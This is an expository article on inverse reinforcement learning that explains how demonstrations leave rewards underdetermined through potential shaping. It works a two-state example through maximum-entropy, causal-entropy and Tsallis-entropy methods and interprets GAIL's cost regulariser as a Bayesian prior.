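# The cost regulariser in maximum-entropy and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning as an implicit prior

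## Why do demonstrations leave the reward open?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. The record consists of demonstrations, such as a person driving a car or guiding a robot arm while a computer logs each situation and the action that followed. From this log, an algorithm produces a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, chosen so that anyone trying to maximise total reward would behave like the demonstrator. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal behaviour reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost, and to economists of the 1970s who wanted to infer utility functions from observed choices. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, introduced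 some of the first machine learning methods for the problem.

Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so an algorithm that returns only one must choose it partly on grounds other than the demonstrations. In three well-known methods, those grounds are design choices that look like technicalities. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes an expert who values some randomness. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) penalises some cost functions more than others. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) can restrict the reward to depend on the state alone. Each choice acts as an implicit prior, meaning a preference among rewards that comes from a modelling choice rather than from the demonstrations. The prior has more influence on the result when the demonstrations rule out fewer rewards.

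### Decision processes and their inverse

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in a state s and picks an action a, and the environment then moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). These probabilities are called the dynamics. "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action. At each step the agent also receives a reward r, which may depend on s, a and s'. Some papers instead use a cost c = −r, which the agent minimises. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent picks action a in state s.

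Later rewards count for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay, so a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … has the return

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value function V(s) is the return that a policy earns on average from state s, and Q(s,a) is the same average when the first action is a. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. Reinforcement learning takes a reward and looks for an optimal policy; inverse reinforcement learning takes the policy, or samples of it, and looks for a reward.

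The occupancy measure ρ(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent is in state s and picks action a. It is the sum, over all steps t, of γᵗ times the probability that the agent is in s and picks a at that step. The expected return is the sum of ρ(s,a)·r(s,a) over all pairs (s,a). If the reward also depends on the next state s', r(s,a) is its average over next states. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected return under every reward.

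### Why not just copy the policy?

Reproducing an expert's behaviour in the same environment does not require knowing the reward. Cao and colleagues note that, given a long enough record, counting how often the expert picks each action in each state recovers the policy. But that policy is specific to the environment. If a driver turns left at the bridge every morning, a machine that copies the record will keep turning left when the bridge is shut. A machine that had the driver's reward, say short journey times, could plan another route. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when public policy changes, so a model built on the old rules mispredicts the effect of the change.

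*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), which introduced AIRL, calls a policy a "less portable representation" than a reward, and adds that one may simply want to know what an agent intends. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly argues for giving the reward to a second agent whose problem differs mildly, for example by having additional states. Learning the reward also has a practical motive. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) notes that a reward is often easier to write by hand than a policy but can still be hard, since even inserting a peg into a hole from camera images takes a non-trivial reward. Walking and driving are harder to specify, but people can easily demonstrate them.

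Whether an answer is good enough depends on which of these uses it is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the application. For imitation in the original environment, any reward whose only optimal policy is the expert's is good enough. A reward has an advantage over a copied policy when the environment changes, but the same change can give different optimal policies to two rewards that shared one in the original environment.

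### The reward that explains everything

If the reward r is 0 everywhere, every trajectory has return 0 and every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The zero reward is therefore consistent with any demonstrations, as is any other constant reward. Cao and colleagues mention a less obvious example, a reward that is positive when the agent does what the expert would do and zero otherwise. If the positive value is the same in every state, the expert's policy is the only optimal one. But this reward only restates the policy and doesn't explain why the expert acted that way.

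*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) sets up a linear program whose constraints a constant reward satisfies, and warns that the solver may return such a reward depending on its objective or tie-breaking rule. A tie-breaking rule gives us little reason to believe that a reward is the right one. Ng and Russell's early remedy was to look, among the rewards that fit, for one that separates the expert's policy from the alternatives as widely as possible. They also used an adjustable penalty which, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, pushes the reward to zero in all but a few states.

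### Potential shaping

Demanding that the expert do strictly better than the alternatives gets rid of the zero reward. It does nothing about potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, and change the reward to

r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any function Φ of the state, where γ is the discount factor and s′ is the state that follows s. They wanted designers to be able to guide a learning agent with extra rewards for progress without changing what the agent should finally do. The theorem is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning because a whole family of rewards, one for every Φ, leads to the same optimal behaviour.

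The proof is short. Think of Φ as a deposit that the agent receives on entering a state and hands back on leaving it. Over three steps the additions to the return, each with its discount, are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)].

The sum telescopes. The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and what remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After n steps the remainder is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). With finitely many states Φ is bounded, and γⁿ shrinks to zero as n grows, so for the whole trajectory

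G' = G − Φ(s₀).

The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and whichever policy was best remains best. As Skalse and colleagues put it, V(s) drops by Φ(s) under every policy. Adding a constant to the reward is a special case. For example, with γ = 0.9, setting Φ = −10 everywhere raises each step's reward by 1.

This argument doesn't use transition probabilities, so it holds for any dynamics, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) also notes. But Fu and colleagues point out that the added term must depend on the next state the agent actually reaches. A shaped reward that depends only on s and a, with the old dynamics built in, can fail when those dynamics change.

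Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the decision process, any other transformation of the reward, except positive linear rescaling, may make a suboptimal policy look best.

### Regularisers and priors

More data can help in some cases, such as states the expert never visits, where the reward is largely open until the demonstrations become more varied. But more data can't distinguish a reward from its shaped version. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that, for experts who act with some randomness, the two give the demonstrations exactly the same likelihood. Choosing between them requires something besides the demonstrations, usually called a "regulariser" or "prior".

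Suppose two flatmates share an electricity meter that shows 10 units a day. A split of 5 and 5 fits the reading, and so does 9 and 1. A statistician who knows that people typically use about 4 units each might pick the split that fits the meter with the smallest sum of squared distances from 4, which is 5 and 5. The sum of squares is a regulariser, a penalty that the fitting procedure places on answers and weighs alongside the data.

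We can describe the same step with a prior, a probability distribution over answers that the statistician holds before looking at the meter. If each person's use follows the same bell curve centred on 4, the most probable split of 10 is again 5 and 5. If the first flatmate's use typically varies half as much as the second's, the penalty on her distance from 4 is four times as heavy, and the most probable split is 4.4 and 5.6.

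In most statistical problems, the prior matters less as data accumulate. But if the data measure only the sum of two quantities, a thousand readings fix the sum very precisely and leave the split between them to the prior. Demonstrations leave the choice among shaped rewards to the prior in the same way. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) describes a natural approach, which is to choose the reward R that maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations minus a penalty Ω(R). The likelihood is constant within a family of shaped rewards, so the penalty alone determines which of them is chosen, however many demonstrations there are.

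### An example with two states

The states are L (left) and R (right). In each, the agent can stay or move, and both actions always succeed. The true reward is 0 in L and 1 in R, regardless of the action, and γ = 0.9. An agent that maximises only return goes to R and stays there forever, earning a return of 10 if it starts in R and 9 if it starts in L.

Human demonstrators are less consistent than that, and maximum-entropy methods allow for it. The entropy of a policy in state s,

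H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

measures how random the choice of action is. It is 0 if the agent always picks the same action and log 2 ≈ 0.69 if it tosses a fair coin between two. The soft-optimal policy is the one that maximises the expected discounted sum of r + λH. The entropy weight λ, also called the temperature, sets the value of randomness: a large λ flattens the choice between actions, and as λ goes to 0 the ordinary optimal policy comes back. On this model, as Gleave and Toyer explain, an expert's lapses count as random mistakes, so the model can accommodate demonstrations that are not perfectly optimal. In the example λ = 1.

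Three equations characterise the soft-optimal policy; Cao and colleagues and Belomestny and colleagues both derive them:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s')]

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

Here E is the average over next states, and V now includes the entropy bonus. The second line is a smoothed maximum of Q.

The example is small enough to solve by hand. From L, staying leads to L and moving leads to R; from R it is the other way round. Either way the agent chooses between the same two destinations, so

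V(L) = 0 + log[exp(0.9·V(L)) + exp(0.9·V(R))]

V(R) = 1 + log[exp(0.9·V(L)) + exp(0.9·V(R))].

The logarithms are identical. Subtracting the first line from the second gives V(R) − V(L) = 1 exactly. The probability of going to R, from either state, is exp(0.9·V(R)) divided by the sum in the brackets. Dividing top and bottom by exp(0.9·V(L)) turns this into

e^0.9/(1 + e^0.9) ≈ 0.711.

So the expert moves out of L about 71 per cent of the time and stays in R about 71 per cent of the time. The values are V(L) = 10·log(1 + e^0.9) ≈ 12.41 and V(R) ≈ 13.41. If the expert starts in L, its occupancy measure is 6.40 discounted visits to R and 3.60 to L. Reward therefore accounts for 6.40 of V(L), and the entropy bonus for the other 6.01.

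Now shape the reward. The telescoping proof carries over to soft-optimal policies, because the entropy bonus depends on the policy alone and shaping leaves it as it was. With Φ(L) = 0 and two different choices of Φ(R), the rewards are:

| State and action | True reward | Shaped, Φ(R) = 1 | Shaped, Φ(R) = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L, move | 0 | 0.9 | 9 |
| R, stay | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
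| R, move | 1 | 0 | −9 |

With Φ(R) = 1, the reward is 0.9 for every arrival in R and 0 for every arrival in L. Both states then have the same value, 12.41, and the odds in favour of R are e^0.9 to 1, as before. With Φ(R) = 10, the rewards in the table look quite unlike the true ones, with 0 for staying in R, 9 for crossing from L to R, and −9 for crossing back. From that column alone, a reader might guess that the expert cares about crossings, but the soft-optimal policy still goes to R with probability 0.711.

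The penalty for crossing back is essential. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that are not differences of a potential, and such a bug can occur with just these two states. Suppose the true reward is supplemented with a bonus of 2 for crossing from L to R, with no penalty for crossing back. An agent that maximises return alone will then move back and forth forever, because leaving R and coming straight back earns 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 over two steps, while staying in R earns 1.9.

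The zero reward no longer fits this expert, because under it the soft-optimal policy picks each of the two actions with equal probability in both states. Exactly one reward still fits for each choice of the two values V(L) and V(R), by a formula of Cao and colleagues.

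## What does entropy regularisation settle, and what does it leave free?

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning began with an attempt to predict taxi routes. For *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues collected GPS records of over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh to learn what the drivers valued in a road. They described each road segment by 22 features, such as its type, speed and number of lanes. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, r = θ·f, and the task is to find the weights θ.

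Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had earlier shown that if the reward is linear in the features, a policy's expected return depends only on its feature counts, which are the expected totals of each feature over a trajectory. A learner that matches the expert's feature counts therefore has the same expected return as the expert, whatever the true weights are. But many policies can have the same feature counts.

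The two-state example shows how different those policies can be. Suppose the only feature is 1 in R and 0 in L. Starting in L, the expert has a discounted feature count of 6.40. An agent that always leaves L but has only a 55 per cent chance of staying in R at each step has the same count, as does an agent that has only a 20 per cent chance of leaving L at each step but never leaves R.

Ziebart and colleagues chose among such candidates by the principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. The principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the constraints, on the grounds that any other would imply a preference that the constraints don't support. In the example, the discounted entropy is 4.41 for the agent that always moves out of L, 1.79 for the agent that never leaves R, and 6.01 for the expert. The expert's entropy is the highest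 possible for a policy with a count of 6.40. Every such policy goes to R with an average probability of 0.711, weighted by discounted visits, and for a given average the entropy is highest when the probability is the same in both states, as it is for the expert.

On a road map, where every turn has a known result, the maximum-entropy principle gives each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Ziebart and colleagues tested this on trips held out of the training data. The model's most likely path shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's real route, compared with 72.4 per cent for the fastest route. This is good evidence that the model predicts drivers' routes, but weaker evidence about the reward weights, since the drivers' true reward was unknown.

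### From a constraint to a reward

The maximum-entropy problem asks for a policy, and the reward comes out as a by-product of the constraint. Write H(π) for the discounted sum of the policy's entropies, F(π) for its feature counts and F(E) for the expert's. The problem is to maximise H(π) subject to F(π) = F(E). Lagrange's method replaces the constraint with a price θ on each feature:

H(π) + θ·(F(π) − F(E)).

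For a fixed θ, θ·F(E) is constant, so the best policy maximises H(π) + θ·F(π). This is the objective of a soft-optimal agent with reward θ·f and entropy weight λ = 1, so the multipliers θ are reward weights.

Gleave and Toyer describe the usual way to find the θ at which the counts match. The procedure computes the soft-optimal policy for the current weights and compares its feature counts with the expert's. It then raises the weight of any feature that the policy collects too little of, lowers the weight of any that it collects too much of, and repeats. In the example, an agent with θ = 0 chooses by coin toss and has a count of 4.5. This is below the expert's 6.40, so θ rises until the counts match at θ = 1. With a linear reward, the same weights also maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations.

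The equations for the soft-optimal policy, the soft Bellman equations, come from solving the agent's problem one decision at a time. Suppose the agent is in state s and Q(s,a) is the value of each action, assuming soft-optimal behaviour afterwards. The agent chooses probabilities p(a) to maximise

Σₐ p(a)·Q(s,a) − λ Σₐ p(a) log p(a),

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. With a multiplier μ for that condition, setting the derivative with respect to p(a) to zero gives

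Q(s,a) − λ log p(a) − λ − μ = 0.

So p(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), and because the probabilities sum to 1, p(a) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ), where the sum is over all actions b. Q(s,a) − λ log p(a) therefore equals λ log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ) for every action. Its average under p is the value of the state, so V(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ). One step earlier, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')], and the same argument applies. If the horizon is finite, we work backwards from the last step. If it is infinite, Gleave and Toyer note that repeating the update converges to a unique solution as long as γ is below 1.

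### Random outcomes

The 2008 method maximised the entropy of whole trajectories. This works on a road map but goes wrong when actions have random results. Gleave and Toyer split a trajectory's entropy into the randomness of the agent's choices and the randomness of the environment's transitions. An agent that maximises the total has a reason to seek out unpredictable places. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the entropy from transitions "bonus entropy".

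Ziebart and colleagues knew of the difficulty and conditioned on the transition probabilities. The exact calculation was intractable, so they assumed that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and weighted each path by exp(total reward) times the product of its transition probabilities. But this approximation treats the agent as if it could make lucky outcomes more likely.

Ziebart (2010), in *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, gave an example that Gleave and Toyer later simplified. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a sure two-step route, or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent collects each reward on arrival. The sure route has weight e^0.9 ≈ 2.46. The shortcut has weight ½·e¹ ≈ 1.36 when it reaches the goal and practically zero when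 it doesn't. With these weights, the agent takes the shortcut 36 per cent of the time, although its expected return is −49.5. Making the bad outcome worse barely changes this, because its weight is already practically zero.

This affects inference as well as prediction. Suppose a careful expert always takes the sure route. The trajectory model can't fit that behaviour just by penalising the bad state, because no penalty there brings the shortcut's probability below 36 per cent. The inferred reward has to favour the halfway point on the sure route or penalise the goal.

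Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by changing which entropy the method maximises. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty of each action given only the states and actions up to that moment, so future states don't influence earlier choices. This changes one line of the calculation. With λ = 1, the 2008 algorithm values a gamble at log E[exp(V(s'))], while the causal version values it at E[V(s')]. For the shortcut, these values are 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.31 and −49.5, so the causal model takes the shortcut with a probability of about e^−50.

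The two versions agree when transitions are deterministic. Researchers still use the causal one. For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to large populations of interacting agents.

### The compatible rewards

So far the reward has determined the policy. To go the other way, take the logarithm of π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), put in r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] for Q(s,a), and solve for the reward:

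r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

Demonstrations can reveal the transition probabilities as well as the policy, but they carry no information about V. Cao and colleagues proved that V can be any function of the state whatever, provided that the expert gives every action a positive probability. To see why, choose a number V(s) for each state and compute r from the formula. Then r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] equals λ log π(a|s) + V(s), and the soft maximum over actions is

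λ log Σₐ exp(log π(a|s) + V(s)/λ) = V(s) + λ log Σₐ π(a|s) = V(s),

because the probabilities add up to 1. The chosen V therefore solves the soft Bellman equations for this reward. Since there is only one solution, V is the reward's true soft value function, and the soft-optimal policy is the expert's.

Two rewards from this family differ by the change in V(s) minus γ times the expected change in V(s'), which is potential shaping averaged over the next state. Under fixed dynamics, shaping is therefore the only ambiguity that a soft-optimal expert leaves. An expert who is simply optimal leaves much more open, because we learn only that the chosen action is at least as good as the others, not by how much. Entropy regularisation turns these inequalities into equations, because for a soft-optimal expert the margin Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) equals λ times the logarithm of π(a|s)/π(b|s).

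Cao and colleagues count how many of the reward's degrees of freedom the policy fixes. A reward on state-action pairs has |S|·|A| entries, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The policy has |A| − 1 independent probabilities in each state, because they sum to 1, so it fixes |S|(|A| − 1) degrees of freedom and leaves |S| free, one for each V(s). With four actions per state, a quarter of the reward's degrees of freedom remain undetermined even when the policy is known perfectly. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses a version of the formula for finite horizons and rewards that can change over time. In that version V can also differ between time steps, so there is the same freedom at every step.

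The constrained problem has the same freedom if there is one feature for each state-action pair. The discounted visits to a state must equal the visits that start there plus γ times the discounted visits that lead into it. Lee, Choi and Oh, in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, write this as one equation per state, and every occupancy measure satisfies these equations. So |S| of the feature counts follow from the others, which makes |S| of the constraints redundant, and the multipliers are therefore not unique.

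Hand-picked features hide this problem. The Pittsburgh road network has more than 300,000 segments and 900,000 transitions between them. By the same count, a reward with a separate entry for each transition would have roughly 300,000 degrees of freedom left even if the drivers' policy were known perfectly. Ziebart and colleagues used only 22 feature weights and one fixed cost per segment. Most shaped versions of a reward can't be written in that form, so their choice of features largely determined which reward was selected.

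The simplest choice in the formula is V = 0 everywhere, which gives the log-policy reward λ log π(a|s). An agent with this reward doesn't need to plan, because the future has the same value wherever it goes. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly make this assumption and so treat the expert as myopic. Their claim seems too strong for deterministic environments, where Gleave and Toyer derive the same exponential formula for trajectories from an agent that plans ahead. The derivation works because the values of intermediate states cancel when we multiply the action probabilities along a path.

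### What happens to the zero reward

Under soft optimality, the zero reward is consistent only with the policy that maximises entropy. That policy is uniform if every state has the same number of actions. Otherwise, it favours actions that leave more choices available later.

Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B. At the first junction, one road leads to a single route and the other leads to a fork between the remaining two. A soft-optimal driver with λ = 1 takes each route with probability one third, and therefore takes the road to the fork two thirds of the time. In the soft Bellman equations, the fork is worth log 2 more than the single road because it offers two ways to continue.

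Entropy regularisation also makes the scale of the reward matter. Doubling the reward makes no difference to an agent that only maximises return, but in the two-state example it would raise the soft-optimal probability of going to R from 0.711 to 0.858. If we know λ, we can therefore infer how much better the better action is from how often the expert picks it.

### One free number in the two-state example

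In the example, V(L) and V(R) are free. Adding the same amount to both only adds a constant to the reward, so the interesting freedom is in the difference d = V(R) − V(L). With λ = 1 the formula gives, for instance,

r(R, stay) = log 0.711 + V(R) − 0.9·V(R).

After we subtract a constant to make the reward for staying in L equal to 0, the whole family is:

| State and action | Any d | d = 1 (truth) | d = 0 | d = 2 |
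|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L, move | 0.9 − 0.9d | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| R, stay | 0.9 + 0.1d | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| R, move | d | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The earlier shaped rewards belong to this family, with d = 1 − Φ(R). Setting d = 0 gives the log-policy reward, up to a constant. At d = 2, moving into R carries a penalty of 0.9, and leaving R gives a higher reward than staying. An agent with that reward still goes to R 71 per cent of the time, because R's value is 2 higher than L's, so the advantage of going there is still 0.9 × 2 − 0.9 = 0.9. At d = −9, R is less valuable than L, although the expert keeps going there.

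The demonstrations do fix some things for every d. Compare a round trip from L to R and back with two steps of staying in L. The round trip earns

(0.9 − 0.9d) + 0.9·d = 0.9

more, whatever d is. Any two paths of equal length that start in the same state and end in the same state work this way, since shaping adds the same amount to both. What the demonstrations can't tell us is how to compare paths that end in different places, because part of the difference could be in the value of the place itself.

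A modeller can fix d without noticing, through the choice of feature. With the single feature "is in R", feature matching gives a weight of 1, so d = 1, which is the true value. With the single feature "arrives in R", which is 1 for moving from L and for staying in R, it gives a weight of 0.9, so d = 0. Both models reproduce the expert's policy exactly, and both features are reasonable descriptions of an agent that likes R. Belomestny and colleagues make the choice explicit by adding a least-squares criterion that picks one compatible reward.

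### The entropy is an assumption too

Everything above takes λ as known. If λ is unknown, so is the scale of the reward, because the rewards compatible with λ = 2 are exactly those compatible with λ = 1, multiplied by 2. The same expert could have a reward gap of 1 between the states with λ = 1, or a gap of 2 with λ = 2. The scale doesn't change which behaviour is optimal for an agent that maximises the learned reward alone. It does matter if someone adds the learned reward to another one, such as a penalty for energy use, or trains a soft-optimal agent with a different λ from the one assumed when learning the reward.

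The form of the entropy is also a choice. Lee and colleagues object that a soft-optimal policy gives every action some probability, which adds up when there are many bad actions. Suppose one action is better than each of ten others by 2. With λ = 1, the soft-optimal agent picks it only 42 per cent of the time. They replace the usual Shannon entropy with a version of Tsallis entropy, which in each state is

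½(1 − Σₐ π(a|s)²).

The resulting policy can give bad actions a probability of exactly zero, and in this case it always picks the best one.

With two actions, let p be the probability of the better one and Δ its advantage in Q. The new policy maximises pΔ + ½(1 − p² − (1 − p)²), and setting the derivative Δ + 1 − 2p to zero gives p = (1 + Δ)/2, up to a maximum of 1. Our expert has p = 0.711, so Δ = 0.422. As before, both states offer the same two destinations, so the difference in their values equals the difference in their rewards, and Δ is 0.9 times the reward gap. The gap is therefore 0.422/0.9 ≈ 0.47. Under Shannon entropy, the same behaviour implied a gap of 1.

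A weight of about 2.13 on the Tsallis entropy would bring this particular gap back to 1, but no weight can make the two models agree in general. Suppose an expert faces two separate decisions, and picks the better option 71.1 per cent of the time in the first and 85.8 per cent in the second. Under Shannon entropy, the better option's advantage is twice as large in the second decision as in the first, while under Tsallis entropy it is only 1.7 times as large, whatever the weight. Both models fit the data perfectly, but they imply different trade-offs for the expert.

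Tsallis entropy also leaves more open. If an action has probability zero, we know only that its value is below some threshold, not how far below, so for such actions we are back to inequalities.

Which entropy is the cautious choice, making the fewest assumptions, depends on how we score mistakes, and the demonstrations don't determine that either. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey proved that, among policies that match the feature counts, the maximum-causal-entropy policy, which uses Shannon entropy, has the smallest worst-case log loss. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a prediction gave to what happened. Lee and colleagues proved the corresponding result for their own entropy and the Brier score, which uses squared errors instead of logarithms.

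### Experts who are not soft-optimal

If the aim is only to perform as well as the expert, the expert need not be soft-optimal. Matching the expert's features guarantees equal performance if the true reward is linear in those features, whatever produced the expert's behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal method on a simulated helicopter, using five flights by a hovering controller with noise added to its actions. A rival method, which looks for a cost that makes the demonstrations optimal, did badly because no cost had an optimal trajectory with the demonstrations' features. The causal method matched the demonstrated performance by design. For quadratic costs like the one in this test, a controller optimised for the learned cost does at least as well as the demonstrations.

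Inferring the reward itself is more fragile. Suppose the driver in the three-route example values all three routes equally and, at each junction, compares the turns only by the best route available after each. Some Bayesian methods for inverse reinforcement learning assume experts of this kind. The driver is indifferent at the first junction and tosses a coin, so the single route has a probability of one half and the two others have a quarter each. If we treat this driver as soft-optimal with λ = 1, we wrongly infer that the single route is worth log 2 ≈ 0.69 more than either of the others. In the two-state example the same mistake would do no harm, because both kinds of expert go to R with probability 0.711.

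Careless errors are a more serious problem. Suppose the true reward gap in the two-state example is 1, and the expert wants only to maximise return but takes the wrong action by mistake once in a hundred steps. Under the soft-optimal model, the estimated gap is log(99)/0.9 ≈ 5.1. If the expert makes a mistake only once in a thousand steps, the estimate rises to 7.7, so it mostly measures how careful the expert is.

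A different λ could correct either estimate on its own, but not the comparison between decisions. Suppose an expert can press a button for a prize worth 10 and, on another occasion, a button for a prize worth 1, and fails to press each button 1% of the time. The soft-optimal model infers that the two prizes are equally valuable, so an agent with the inferred reward would be indifferent if it had to choose between them.

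## In what sense is a cost regulariser a prior?

Ziebart and colleagues limited the possible rewards by building them from a few features. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, dropped that restriction and allowed any function of state and action as a cost. With so much freedom it is easy to overfit a finite set of demonstrations, so they added a regulariser ψ, a convex function that assigns a penalty to each cost function. Convexity means that the average of two costs never has a higher penalty than the average of their two penalties. With λ = 1, their version of inverse reinforcement learning looks for the cost c that maximises

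−ψ(c) + min over π of (−H(π) + E_π[c]) − E_E[c],

where E_π[c] is the expected discounted cost of policy π and E_E[c] is the expert's. The last two terms favour a cost that is low for the expert and high for other policies. If they are a log-likelihood, then −ψ(c) stands where Bayes' rule puts the logarithm of a prior.

### The objective as a likelihood

Let r = −c. Minimising −H(π) + E_π[c] is the same as maximising H(π) + E_π[r], and the soft-optimal policy π_c does this. The maximum is its average value at the start, E[V(s₀)]. Without ψ, the objective is therefore

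E_E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] − E[V(s₀)].

Next, take the log-likelihood of the expert's actions under π_c, weighting step t by γᵗ. The logarithm of π_c(a|s) is Q(s,a) − V(s), or r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s). The expert's transitions follow the same dynamics, so on average we can replace E[V(s')] by the value of the state that the expert actually reached. The weighted sum is then

Σₜ γᵗrₜ + Σₜ (γᵗ⁺¹V(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗV(sₜ)).

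The second sum telescopes to −V(s₀), so the average over the expert's trajectories equals the objective above. Gleave and Toyer derive the same identity for finite horizons. A trajectory's likelihood also contains the transition probabilities, but they don't depend on c, so they don't affect which cost is best.

In the two-state example, the true reward gives 6.40 − 12.41 = −6.01, which is the negative of the expert's entropy. The zero reward gives 0 − 10·log 2 ≈ −6.93, which is the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions if we model them as fair coin tosses.

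Two qualifications apply. First, likelihoods don't normally have discounts, and Gleave and Toyer point out that the discounted version isn't a normalised probability distribution. With γ = 0.9, for example, the two outcomes of a coin toss at the second step get 0.5^0.9 ≈ 0.54 each, which adds up to 1.07. But we can recover an ordinary likelihood by supposing that each recording of the expert stops with probability 1 − γ after every step, which gives an average of 10 actions per recording in this example. Step t then appears in a recording with probability γᵗ, so the ordinary log-likelihood of the recorded actions equals the discounted one on average.

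Second, the identity holds only on average over the environment's transitions. Suppose an action leads to R half the time, but the expert happened to reach R in six out of ten attempts. The likelihood of the expert's choices doesn't depend on this luck, but the objective does, because the expert's sampled cost includes it. If we shape the reward with a potential Φ(R), the objective changes in proportion to Φ(R), so without ψ we could raise the objective indefinitely by making Φ(R) more negative. Gleave and Toyer regard the identity as a reasonable approximation for large datasets. The identity is exact in the two-state example because every action there has a deterministic result.

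### From penalties to priors

Write ℓ(c) for the average log-likelihood per demonstration. With N demonstrations, maximising ℓ(c) − ψ(c) is the same as maximising N·ℓ(c) − N·ψ(c), which is the logarithm of

exp(N·ℓ(c)) × exp(−N·ψ(c)).

The first factor is the likelihood of all the demonstrations. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a cost is proportional to its likelihood times its prior probability. The regularised method therefore returns the most probable cost, or maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, under a prior proportional to exp(−Nψ(c)). The standard penalties correspond to the following priors, with sums over all state-action pairs.

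| Regulariser ψ(c) | Prior on costs |
|---|---|
| Constant | Flat: every cost is equally probable |
| (α/2)·Σ c² | Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/(Nα) |
| β·Σ \|c\| | Laplace, with a sharp peak at 0 and width 1/(Nβ) |
| 0 inside a class of costs, infinite outside | Uniform on the class, zero outside |

The N in the prior is odd, since a belief held before seeing any data can't depend on how many demonstrations will follow. To represent a fixed prior, ψ has to shrink in proportion to 1/N. For example, if the reward is θ in R and 0 in L, a standard normal prior on θ and an average expert count of 6.40 give a MAP estimate of 0.64 after one demonstration, 0.94 after ten and 0.994 after a hundred. This is how data normally outweigh a prior. But if the penalty stays at θ²/2 per demonstration, the estimate is 0.64 however many there are. Ho and Ermon's theory keeps ψ fixed even when the expert's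 policy is known exactly, so their ψ acts like a prior that becomes stronger as data accumulate.

The regulariser in the last row of the table is always zero or infinity, so multiplying it by N doesn't change it, and data can't outweigh this prior either. If the class requires θ to be at most 0.5, the estimate stays at 0.5 and the resulting agent goes to R 61 per cent of the time instead of 71. Ho and Ermon show that earlier "apprenticeship learning" algorithms, with an entropy term added, use a regulariser of this kind, where the class consists of certain weighted sums of features. This is why those algorithms can fail to imitate an expert whose behaviour no cost in the class explains well. AIRL's restriction to state-only rewards is also a prior of this kind.

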